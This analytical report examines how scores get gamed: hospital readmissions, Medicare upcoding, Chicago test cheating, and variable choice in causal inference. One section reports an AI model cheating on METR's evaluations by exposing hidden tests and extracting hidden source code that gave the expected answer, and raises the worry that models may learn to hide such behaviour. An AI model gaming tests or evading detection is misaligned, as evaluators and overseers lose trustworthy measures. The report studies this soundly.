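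MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, believes that sicker patients account for some of the rise. Hospitals were admitting fewer people, and those they did admit seem to have been sicker. The share of heart failure patients who went home without needing home health care fell from 49.1 per cent in 2010 to 45.1 per cent in 2017, while more went to hospices, to nursing facilities or home with care. Coding conventions do not affect these figures. MedPAC says it is difficult to say exactly how much of the reduction came from better outcomes and how much from coding.

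Hospitals could also have lowered the rate by changing which patients counted as having pneumonia. If they moved the patients most likely to return into another diagnosis, the readmission rate should fall more under a narrow definition of pneumonia than under a broad one that still included those patients. *Changes in coding of pneumonia and impact on the hospital readmission reduction* found that, while the programme was being introduced, the rate fell by 1.07 points a year under the narrow definition and by 1.28 under the broad one. The study concludes that changes in the coding of pneumonia admissions do not explain the reduction. This is compatible with the result of Ody and colleagues, because they examined how sick patients looked, not which patients counted as having pneumonia.

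A hospital can also keep a returning patient "under observation", which Medicare does not count as a readmission. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* tested whether this explained the fall in readmissions. After the programme was announced, the yearly trend in readmissions for the penalised conditions dropped by an additional 0.41 points, or by 0.39 points if observation stays count as returns, so the extra stays explain little of the fall.

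The strongest evidence that hospitals responded to the penalties comes from a later period. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* followed hospitals from 2016 to 2019. Excess readmissions fell among hospitals penalized in 2016, and fell most where the most money was at stake. They rose by 4 to 7 per cent at hospitals with no incentive. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones, accounted for about a third of the association with the size of the incentive. The longer claims form does not explain the rest, but excess readmissions are still measured against a predicted rate, so more aggressive coding could have contributed by raising that rate.

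### Medicare risk scores

Recording more diagnoses can also earn money directly. Private insurers that contract with Medicare report their members' diagnoses to the government, which uses them to set its payment for each member's care. Some insurers report unwarranted diagnoses, an illegal practice called upcoding. It costs US taxpayers more than $12 billion a year, according to *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024).

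The coarse variable is the share of an insurer's members reported to have a diagnosis, such as diabetes. Its components are the share who have the condition and the excess that the insurer adds. "Improvement" is an odd word for a rise in this variable, because a higher value indicates sicker members. The question is whether a high reported share is accurate or inflated.

Chang and colleagues assume that insurer p chooses the reported share d that maximises

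R(d) − λ_p · c(d − d*_p)

where d*_p is the true share among its members, R is the payment, and c is the cost of reporting more than the truth. The number λ_p measures the insurer's reluctance to game. An insurer with a low λ_p cares little about the cost and inflates its figures more.

In their example, R(d) = d and c is the square of the excess. Setting the derivative to zero gives an excess of 1/(2λ_p), so the two insurers in the example report these shares:

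| | True share | λ | Excess | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer 1 | 5% | 10 | 5 points | 10% |
| Insurer 2 | 12% | 30 | 1.7 points | 13.7% |

Insurer 2 reports more diabetes although it games less, because its members are sicker. An auditor who sees only the reported shares cannot work out λ. It could be arbitrarily high if all the reported cases are genuine, and its lower bound comes from assuming that none are. That bound is 5 for Insurer 1 and 3.66 for Insurer 2, so ranking the insurers by it would put them in the wrong order.

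Chang and colleagues compare insurers on the same members. If the first insurer had the second one's members, it would report 12 + 5 = 17 per cent, compared to the second insurer's 13.7 per cent. Nobody observes the 17 per cent, but an auditor can estimate it from the first insurer's reports on members with similar recorded characteristics. The insurer is the treatment and the reported diagnosis is the outcome. Chang and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, ranking insurers by these estimated effects also ranks them by their willingness to game. An auditor would then know which insurers to investigate first, but not how many of any insurer's diagnoses were false.

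The proof requires that all insurers face the same payment rule and, apart from λ, the same cost function. It also requires that the auditor observe every characteristic that affects both which insurer a person has and whether she receives the diagnosis. Finally, every kind of member must have some chance of being with each insurer, or some kinds could not be compared across insurers.

The strongest assumption is that any difference between the reported share and the true share comes from gaming. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out differences in the quality of care. Suppose one insurer pays for thorough check-ups that find diabetes other insurers miss. It would report more cases among members with the same recorded characteristics, and the method would rank it as more willing to game. "Reports more than others would" is therefore another coarse variable, because both false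 diagnoses and better detection raise it.

The recorded characteristics must be truthful too. If they include earlier diagnoses, an insurer that has inflated everything for years will have members who look sick on paper. The method will compare them with people elsewhere who really are sick, and much of the gaming will disappear. (Chang and colleagues state the assumption but do not draw this consequence.)

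The method was tested mainly on simulated data, with 20 insurers of 500 members each, where it was known which insurers were gaming. In one test, the insurers' populations differed a great deal and an auditor could investigate seven insurers. The version of the method that did best in such conditions found 86 per cent of the five worst offenders on average, while an anomaly detector, which looks for unusual records, found 52 per cent. That version had no advantage over the anomaly detector when the populations did not differ. When they differed most, ranking insurers by their reported shares did worse than choosing at random. The simulation satisfied all the causal assumptions by design, so the results do not show how well the method works when these assumptions fail.

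For the test on real data, Chang and colleagues used 37,893 people with Medicare claims and treated each US state as one agent, because insurers' claims are not widely available. They ranked the states by how often providers diagnosed uncomplicated diabetes in 2019, given each patient's 2018 diagnoses, age and similar details. Since nobody knows the true ranking, they checked theirs against 104 statistics about health care in each state. For-profit providers, whom researchers already suspected of upcoding more, were more common in states that ranked high for gaming.

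This is weak support. The strongest of these positive correlations was 0.29 (p = .036), and the next had a p-value of .053. Among 104 statistics with no real connection to the ranking, we would expect about five to have a p-value below .05 by chance. Chang and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say many of the correlations are not significant.

### School test scores in Chicago

Unlike Medicare, which has no second record of who is really ill, schools can often give pupils a second test. In the 1996–97 school year, the Chicago Public Schools placed 71 elementary schools on academic probation under a new accountability policy. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* reports that teachers and administrators at these schools were extremely worried about losing their jobs. Scores on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, on which the policy relied, rose substantially in the second half of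 the 1990s. The policy may not have caused the rise, because the mix of pupils may also have changed. For example, an influx of recent immigrants might have lowered scores, and a return of middle-class families might have raised them.

In *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, Jacob (2005) found that reading and maths scores on the Iowa test rose sharply after Chicago's accountability policy began, relative to both the city's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. The policy did not improve younger pupils' scores on a state test that had no consequences for schools or pupils. When Jacob examined the Iowa test question by question, the gains seemed to come from skills specific to that test and from pupils trying harder.

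If the label is general knowledge of reading and maths, the verdict on the younger pupils changes from improvement to something close to gaming. Trying harder on the day raises a score without learning, although it may also make the score more accurate if pupils did not try hard before. Test-specific skills are harder to judge, because pupils may have learned something real that another test gives less weight.

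In an invented example, computation makes up 70 per cent of one maths test and 30 per cent of another, and problem-solving makes up the rest. A year of drill raises the share of computation questions that pupils answer correctly from 60 to 70 per cent, but they do no better on problem-solving. Their score rises by 7 points on the first test and only 3 on the second, although they have learned the same amount of computation whichever test they take. A difference between the gains on two tests therefore doesn't by itself show that one of the gains was false.

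Jacob also found that teachers placed more pupils in special education, pre-emptively held more back a year, and spent less time on science and social studies. The first two changes can alter which pupils a school's scores represent. Reading and maths scores do not measure the loss of science teaching. Splitting the maths score into separate skills, however finely, would not show any of these changes.

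Some teachers and administrators cheated. Jacob and Levitt used statistical methods to detect suspicious answers, and estimate that cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago elementary classrooms each year. If one classroom in twenty cheats, the citywide average rises by a twentieth of that classroom's gain. Cheating on this scale could therefore explain only a small part of a large citywide rise, though it could explain all of the rise in a single classroom. Jacob and Levitt also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly minor changes in incentives, which is evidence that a reward can change the mix of ways people earn it.

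Scores can also mislead when every gain is real. Some accountability systems count the pupils who reach a fixed standard instead of averaging everyone's results. A school then gains nothing by helping a pupil who will fall short anyway or one who is sure to pass. Suppose a teacher gives ten borderline pupils extra help, and each improves by two points and passes. Twenty weaker pupils get less attention and lose three points each. The number who pass rises by ten, but the class's total score falls by 40 points.

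### An AI model that cheats on its tests

AI evaluators have the same difficulty with the number of tasks a model passes. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by running the model on software tasks of different lengths.

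A run can count as "task passed" because the model solved the task as intended or because it cheated, METR's term for exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

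Its estimate of the time horizon depends on what it does with these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first figure puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The third figure is more than twenty times the first. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

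An invented example shows what each way of scoring cheating runs assumes. In ten runs on a long task, a model solves the task properly in three, fails in three and cheats successfully in four. Counting cheating as failure gives a pass rate of 30 per cent, which would be the model's pass rate without cheating if none of the four cheating runs could have succeeded by permitted means. Counting it as success gives 70 per cent, which would be correct if all four could have. Leaving the four out gives three passes in six, or 50 per cent, and assumes that without cheating the model would have done as well in those runs as in the others. There is no particular reason to believe this, since a model may cheat most on tasks it cannot otherwise solve. In METR's data, leaving out the cheating runs also removed all the results for several long tasks, and long tasks are the most informative for a capable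 model.

The bounds of 30 and 70 per cent hold only if METR catches all the cheating. Any cheating it misses counts as honest success, so even the lowest estimate could be too high. METR believes that the evaluator's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect the rate of cheating.

If the label is the ability to finish software tasks within the rules, a successful cheating run is gaming, but an evaluator who wanted to know whether a model could break out of a restricted environment might take the same run as evidence of skill. METR instead fell back on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

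METR is similarly cautious about the cheating rate itself. It found the model's cheating fairly easy to see, and took that as a sign that OpenAI could also detect worse behaviour. METR says it could become more worried if later models seem to misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Detected cheating can fall because models cheat less or because they hide it better, so the detected rate, which an evaluator would use to decide whether to trust the test score, is also a coarse variable.

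### What the components leave out

In all four cases, splitting the score replaced a simple verdict with a mixed one, but at least one component can still change for several reasons.

| Score | Component that is still coarse | Ways it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted readmission rate | Coded severity | Sicker patients, a longer form, aggressive coding |
| Reported diagnoses | Excess over what other insurers would report | False diagnoses, better detection |
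| Iowa test score | Skill specific to the test | Real learning of a narrow topic, familiarity with the questions |
| Tasks passed | Runs without detected cheating | Honest solutions, cheating that nobody noticed |

The researchers chose their components largely by what they could observe. Insurance claims record how many diagnoses a doctor entered but not why, and test data record which questions a pupil got right but not how she prepared. Choosing different components can change the verdict, as it did when Ody and colleagues separated the effect of the longer claims form from the rest of coded severity.

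Few of the studies measured the outcomes people care about most, such as whether hospital patients survive. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* examined deaths as well as readmissions between 2006 and 2014. After the programme was announced, the adjusted readmission rate among heart attack patients fell by 0.059 percentage points a month, and once the penalties began it fell by 0.042 points a month. Their death rate in the 30 days after discharge did not change significantly in either period.

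If the label is survival, these figures show no benefit to heart attack patients from the fall in readmissions, much as raising HDL cholesterol in drug trials did not reliably prevent heart disease. They also show no sign that patients were harmed because hospitals turned away those who needed to return, as some observers feared. But a steady death rate does not prove that the programme had no effect on deaths, because we don't know what would have happened without it. Patients also have other reasons to prefer staying out of hospital, so fewer readmissions could still be worth having.

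The other cases have even less direct evidence. Chang and colleagues had no independent record of who had diabetes. Jacob checked the Iowa test against another test, which gives some evidence but does not show what the pupils could do years later. METR had no measurement of how GPT-5.6 Sol performs on long, real tasks with no hidden answer to extract.

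## Which variables to choose

Ody and colleagues changed the verdict on hospital readmissions by separating the longer claims form from the rest of coded severity. Their split seems better than the one it replaced. If no way of dividing up a score were better than any other, a verdict of gaming would depend as much on the analyst's choice of variables as on what hospitals did. Choosing among such divisions is what philosophers of science call the problem of variable choice. They write about causal inference in general, and this report adds the applications to hiring and gaming below.

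### Woodward's criteria

In 2016, the philosopher James Woodward proposed criteria for choosing variables that help people find causal explanations. He defends interventionism, which explains causation in terms of what would happen under interventions. He asks, among other things, for well-defined interventions, variables that we can change independently of each other, stable relations, and causes described at the right level of detail. Most of these criteria concern how variables relate to each other, so a variable that suits the study of one outcome may not suit another.

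Dong divides the demand for well-defined interventions into two parts. The first is that the effect must be reasonably determinate under interventions that change the outcome only through the cause. The number of open-source contributions fails this test if a difficult contribution adds two points of skill and an easy one subtracts a point. It would pass if the label were instead knowledge of the software that projects use to exchange code, and every contribution taught this equally well, even though applicants could contribute in as many ways as before.

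Second, the intervention we have must let us identify the effect. If the company sends applicants to a camt where they make difficult contributions and also attend lectures, the lectures may raise skill too. Dong doesn't reject such an intervention outright, because a company that knows the lectures' separate effect can subtract it.

Woodward also prefers variables that we can set in any combination. The total and its two parts can't all be on the list, since any two of them determine the third. The numbers of difficult and easy contributions can be set more independently, but an applicant with ten free hours may have to give up ten easy contributions to make one difficult one.

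A relation is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. The relation between the count and skill is not very stable, because the regression slope is 3v − 1, where v is the share of the variation in the count that comes from difficult contributions. A company would find a slope of 0.8 at an office where v is 0.6 and a slope of −0.4 at an office where v is 0.2.

Weichwald and Peters propose treating such failures as a warning. A model built on the causes of an outcome should carry over to new settings that leave the causal mechanisms intact. If it doesn't, either the model includes the wrong causes or its variables have the wrong granularity. The company would therefore have reason to suspect its count, but would not know which of the two faults was responsible. A steady slope would be weaker evidence in the count's favor. If v had been 0.5 at every office and in every year,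 the slope would always have been 0.5, and the count would have looked stable until the company announced a reward and the mix changed.

Woodward also favours variables that people can measure and manipulate. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* makes such reasons central, and argues for justifying the choice by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. The count does best on these practical criteria, because a computer can produce it in seconds, whereas an engineer has to read a contribution to judge its difficulty. So the criteria conflict, and the company has to decide how much accuracy it will give up to save the engineer's time.

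The criteria can also be hard to apply because, as Greene (2020) argues in *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences*, they fit the social sciences poorly, where many concepts are loose clusters or permanently in dispute. "Open-source contribution" is a modest example, since some people would include reviewing another person's code and others would not. Dong explains that this matters for interventions because "change X" describes different acts if X consists of A, B and C on one understanding and only of A and B on another. Suppose that reviewing code teaches people a great deal. An applicant who gives up one spelling correction to do one code review becomes a better engineer, but her count stays the same if reviews are included and falls by one if they are not.

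### Red, scarlet and the right level of detail

The idea of a right level of detail owes much to an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things is shown a scarlet target, and it pecks. "Because the target was red" seems a better explanation than "because the target was scarlet", since the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. "Because the target was coloured" would be too broad, since the pigeon ignores green. A cause is proportional to its effect if it includes the detail that makes a difference to the effect and no more.

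This requirement is closely related to ambiguous manipulation. If a variable has only the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet", setting it to "not scarlet" might make the target crimson, which the pigeon would peck, or green, which it wouldn't. The variable is ambiguous at that value, just as total cholesterol is ambiguous at Medium. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" has a determinate effect at both values. A variable that lists every shade also has a determinate effect at each value, but it keeps distinctions that make no difference to whether the pigeon pecks.

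A company could choose a feature that is too specific or too general. If it recorded only whether applicants had made difficult contributions in Python, and the programming language made no difference to learning, the feature would be too specific, like "scarlet". An applicant who switched to equally difficult work in Java would seem to have given up something valuable. A plain count of contributions is too general, like "coloured". "Difficult contributions" is proportional if only difficulty matters and it has only two levels. If applicants learn a little more with every increase in difficulty, the company needs to record difficulty on a scale.

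For Woodward, a causal claim can be true without being proportional. The scarlet of the target did cause the pecking, and difficult Python work does improve an applicant. But such claims may mislead people into inferring, for example, that other languages don't help.

Critics also object that proportionality can favor a worse explanation. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles it or offers it food. "Either the target was red, or someone tickled the pigeon, or someone offered it food" then fits the pecking more closely than "the target was red", but explains it less well because it lumps together unrelated processes. Likewise, the variable "did something that raised her skill" fits an applicant's improvement perfectly but gives her no idea what to do. Proportionality therefore has to be combined with some other restriction on what may count as a variable.

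### The same system in other variables

Proportionality compares finer descriptions with coarser ones. Spirtes is mainly concerned with descriptions that are equally fine, because we can translate each into the other without losing anything. His simplest example has two particles whose positions, P₁ and P₂, stay constant over time. Across a population of such pairs, the positions are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Neither affects the other. Spirtes then describes the same particles with two new variables:

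C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂

C and D each have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is .8. An analyst would normally explain such a strong correlation by an effect of one variable on the other or by a common cause. Neither explanation is correct here. C and D at a given moment are just the positions described another way, so the positions are not a common cause of them.

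In a second example, there is a real causal arrow, and the translation distorts it. Leaving out the time steps, the original equations are

A := e_A and B := 3A + e_B

where the e terms are independent noise. Let C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B, as before, so that A = (2C − D)/3. Let e_C = 2e_A + e_B and e_D = e_A + 2e_B. If we substitute these into the original equations, the system settles into

C := D − e_C and D := (4/3)C + (1/3)e_D

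For instance, if e_A is 1 and e_B is 0, then A is 1 and B is 3, so C is 5 and D is 7, and both new equations hold. But the original model had one arrow, from A to B, while the new one has arrows in both directions between C and D, and its noise terms are correlated. Standard methods for discovering causes can handle either correlated noise or two-way causation, though they become slower and less informative. Spirtes knew of no method proven reliable for both together.

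If A is contributions and B is skill, the original model is a version of the learning model, in which the verdict on gaming depends on one arrow. Someone who describes applicants by C and D can't find that arrow. But neither C nor D is skill, so an evaluator who wants to know whether an applicant gamed the classifier has to translate them back into skill, the label, and she then finds the same rise in skill as before. The label gives her a fixed reference that a researcher with no particular outcome in mind lacks.

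Could experiments show which variables are the right ones? Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, takes up the two-particle example and extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general. The next table applies two experiments to one pair of particles. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

| | P₁ | P₂ | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
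| After the first experiment | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After the second experiment | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A researcher who uses positions as variables will call the first experiment a clean intervention on P₁ and the second a clumsy one that disturbed both particles. A researcher who uses C and D will call the second a clean intervention on C and the first a clumsy one. They agree about where the particles ended up, and both correctly predict what happens afterwards. Further experiments won't settle their disagreement, because each researcher has to choose variables before saying which experiments changed only one thing.

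The title of Eberhardt's paper alludes to "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. It applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. To us it looks like an artificial mixture of colour and date, but to someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" looks like the mixture, because she needs a date to define it.

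Simplicity favours the positions over C and D because the positions avoid an unexplained correlation, but it doesn't always favour one pair of variables over another. If the positions are normally distributed, their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent with mean 0 and variance 1. They need no arrows between them either, so the two pairs are equally simple. With other distributions, one pair can be simpler. If a separate coin toss puts each particle at either +1 or −1, the sum is zero exactly when the difference isn't, so the sum and difference are dependent and the original pair is simpler. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* might suggest using independence as a test in hiring, but a company would need more than the total, and it would have to assume that the real causes vary independently. Applicants' difficult and easy contributions may not, since both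 take time.

One argument for choosing positions as the variables is that each position belongs to one particle, whereas reliably changing C without D would require moving two particles at once, in exactly the right proportion. Spirtes grants that this might settle the case of the particles but doubts that it helps with most of the systems people study. When someone passes a law or prescribes a drug, usually nobody knows beforehand which variable the act will change. IQ and personality don't occupy separate places as particles do, and neither do GDP and inflation.

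Spirtes also shows how ambiguity enters when an analyst translates a system into new variables and then drops one. Let A and B be two yes-or-no facts, and let C record only whether they differ. If the analyst describes the system with A and C, changing C alone means changing B, whereas if the analyst uses B and C, it means changing A. If the analyst uses only C, neither reading is more natural than the other. Suppose A and B record whether an applicant has completed the first and second of two training modules, and she has completed neither. She can change C by completing either one. If only the first module teaches anything, completing it is improvement and completing the second is not, but C has the same value in both cases.

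### When any network matches any algorithm

The freedom to translate also affects tests of whether a coarse model fits. Researchers often try to match a neural network's internal activity to the steps of a simpler algorithm. One way they test a match is the interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the state that another input would produce, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm's output would if they swapped the corresponding variable. The accuracy of a match is the share of these tests it passes.

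Before testing, researchers choose an alignment map, which is an invertible function that translates each layer's activity into new variables. They then assign separate groups of these variables to the steps of the algorithm. Most studies use linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map is unrestricted.

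Two of the assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal states and that, for every possible output, each layer has an internal state that leads to it. Roughly, the first assumption lets an unlimited map identify the input from the internal state and compute what the algorithm would do. The second lets it select an internal state that makes the network give that answer, so the map, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm.

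The experiments suggest that this worry also applies in practice. In one task, a network sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An earlier study with linear maps had found the algorithm easier to match to the first layer. Sutter and colleagues found that this pattern disappeared with more complex maps, and that even networks with random weights reached more than 80 per cent accuracy. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "When Ana and Ben left, Ben gave the keys to", where the right continuation is "Ana". Their maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models with random weights. The maps could also match the algorithm to the smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

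The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, which removes the problem. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear map could miss it. A researcher could instead report how complex a map had to be, which would be informative because Sutter and colleagues found that the complexity needed for a perfect match fell as training progressed. However, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy is worth. A third reply is to check first whether the network does the task. The formal definition implies that the network and the algorithm give the same outputs when nobody intervenes, so a model that fails the task doesn't meet the definition, whatever its accuracy under interchange interventions. This check excludes untrained models, but it doesn't distinguish between two algorithms that both give the right answers.

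The result doesn't justify using the contribution count as a measure of skill, because the company has already fixed its map as addition, and many different applicants have the same total. The danger arises when someone can redefine the variable until it fits the data. Suppose a company has records of 100 applicants, no two alike, and defines a "serious contributor" as anyone on its list of applicants whose skill later rose. Every serious contributor in the records improved, but the company can't tell whether the next applicant is one.

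A contrasting example is the score M = 2A − B, where A counts difficult contributions and B counts easy ones. If Y = 2A − B + U, then Y = M + U, so raising M has the same effect on skill however an applicant does it. Someone also chose this variable with the outcome in mind, but it has only two weights, the company can estimate them from the effects of the two kinds of contribution, and it can calculate M for a new applicant before learning anything about her skill. If the weights are wrong, her results will be evidence against them. The lesson from neural networks therefore still allows us to design a coarse variable to fit an outcome, provided that something other than the fit restricts the design.

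### Who or what selects the variables?

On one view, causal structure determines the right variables, and an analyst's job is to find them. On another, causal structure allows several adequate sets of variables, and we choose among them according to our purposes. On a third, a verdict holds only relative to a stated set of variables. The table compares the three views' premises.

| Premise | Structure fixes the variables | Purposes select among sets | Verdicts are relative to a set |
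|---|---|---|---|
| What a specific action does to a person doesn't depend on vocabulary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some sets of variables are better than others | Yes | Yes, for a given purpose | They may be more convenient |
| Causal structure alone selects one set | Yes | No | No |
| "Raising this feature is gaming" can be true without naming a variable set | Yes | Yes, if the purpose is clear | No |

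The best argument for the first view is that some groupings don't depend on vocabulary. If we fix the label and sort all the detailed states of an applicant by their effects on it, we get the same groups whether we describe the states by A and B or by any lossless translation of them. Data can help find these groups. In a talk, Eberhardt presents a theorem which implies that, under certain assumptions, the distinctions that matter causally are almost always among those that show up in observational data, so a researcher needs only a few experiments to find out which ones matter.

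But the groups depend on the label and on how detailed the original states were. Groups of states also don't determine which variable to hold fixed when we raise another. We can use them to tell that an applicant improved when she moved from one state to another, but not whether "making more contributions" is improvement. The first view is therefore most convincing about specific changes and least convincing about general statements, which people usually want from a list of good and bad features.

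Dong holds a version of the second view. He asks whether we should use X as a cause in a certain kind of study, rather than whether X is a cause. Woodward adds that purposes don't make the answer subjective, because once someone has settled on a goal, facts about the system determine which variables serve it. This explains why total cholesterol can be the right variable for a study of one disease and the wrong one for another.

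The most serious objection is that the people who choose the purpose may have an interest in the verdict. A company that wants cheap screening could say that the count serves its purpose and so is an adequate variable. A defender of the second view can answer that the company has confused two purposes. It wants to hire skilled engineers, which determines the label, and to save money, which determines how much information it collects about the label. Saving money might justify using the count, but correcting a spelling error still wouldn't improve anyone's skill. This answer works only if the company has stated its label openly, and people may still object to the label.

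The third view has support in the history of interventionism. Woodward's original 2003 definition of causation was relative to a set of variables. In 2008 he loosened this for the most general notion of a cause, so that X causes Y if it meets the definition relative to at least one set of variables. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the relative version, starting from interventionism's practical aim of helping people reason about how they could change things.

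A definition that requires only "at least one set" of variables doesn't work for gaming, whether or not it is the better one for causation in general. Raising the contribution count is improvement if easy contributions stay fixed and harmful gaming if difficult ones do, so this definition would make it both. A person who calls it gaming has to say what stays fixed, and this is the best reason to accept that verdicts on features are relative to a set of variables.

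Not everything is relative in that way. An applicant who loses a point of skill loses it whichever list of variables is used. A company also can't end an argument by publishing its list, because the list may fail Woodward's criteria. Calling all verdicts relative may make such criticism seem pointless. If the label is skill and applicants choose between difficult and easy work, a list that contains only the count is worse than one that separates difficult work from easy work.

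The second view therefore looks the strongest for verdicts on gaming, as long as the purpose enters through the label. Given the label, what each action does is a matter of fact. The third view usefully adds that a general claim about a feature is incomplete until someone states what may change along with that feature.

### Should we always use the finest variables?

Always using the finest variables available would avoid only some of these disputes. It would have prevented the trouble with total cholesterol, but the particles' positions and their translations C and D are equally fine, so fineness gives no reason to prefer either pair. The same is true of a list with the difficult and easy contributions and a list with the total and one of those contributions.

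Fine variables also take a lot of time to measure. Suppose applicants make 550 contributions and an engineer needs ten minutes to judge the difficulty of each. Judging them all would take her about 92 hours, while judging a random sample of 60 would take ten. If five of the 60 are difficult, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of difficult contributions runs from about 4 to 18 per cent. This is well below the one-third at which rewarding contributions starts to raise average skill, so spending another 82 hours judging the rest would not change the company's conclusion about the rule.

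More detail also leaves fewer examples of each kind of contribution. If the company recorded ten yes-or-no properties of each contribution, there would be 1,024 possible kinds, and at least 474 of them would have no examples. For most of the rest, the company could not estimate an effect. Dong would also keep some coarse variables because they simplify causal models and can reveal patterns that hold across many cases. In his view, we need not abandon a variable as long as the differences between its realisations stay within reasonable limits.

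Finer variables may themselves be too coarse, as HDL cholesterol may be. The advice can still be followed, because a split need not leave an ambiguity behind. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a forum post, observes that many arrangements of atoms can produce the same level of LDL cholesterol. If they all have the same effect on heart disease, as the post assumes in its example, a doctor can ignore the differences between them.

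A company that wants only a verdict can stop even earlier, once none of the remaining differences would change the verdict. Suppose half of all difficult contributions solve a new problem and half adapt a solution from another project. If solving adds 2.5 points of skill and adapting adds 1.5, both are improvement and the company doesn't need to separate them. If solving instead adds 4.5 points and adapting takes away half a point, adapting is harmful gaming and the company has to separate the two. The average effect of a difficult contribution is two points in both cases, so the company can't use the average to decide whether to stop. It has to examine some contributions more closely than its final rule will require.
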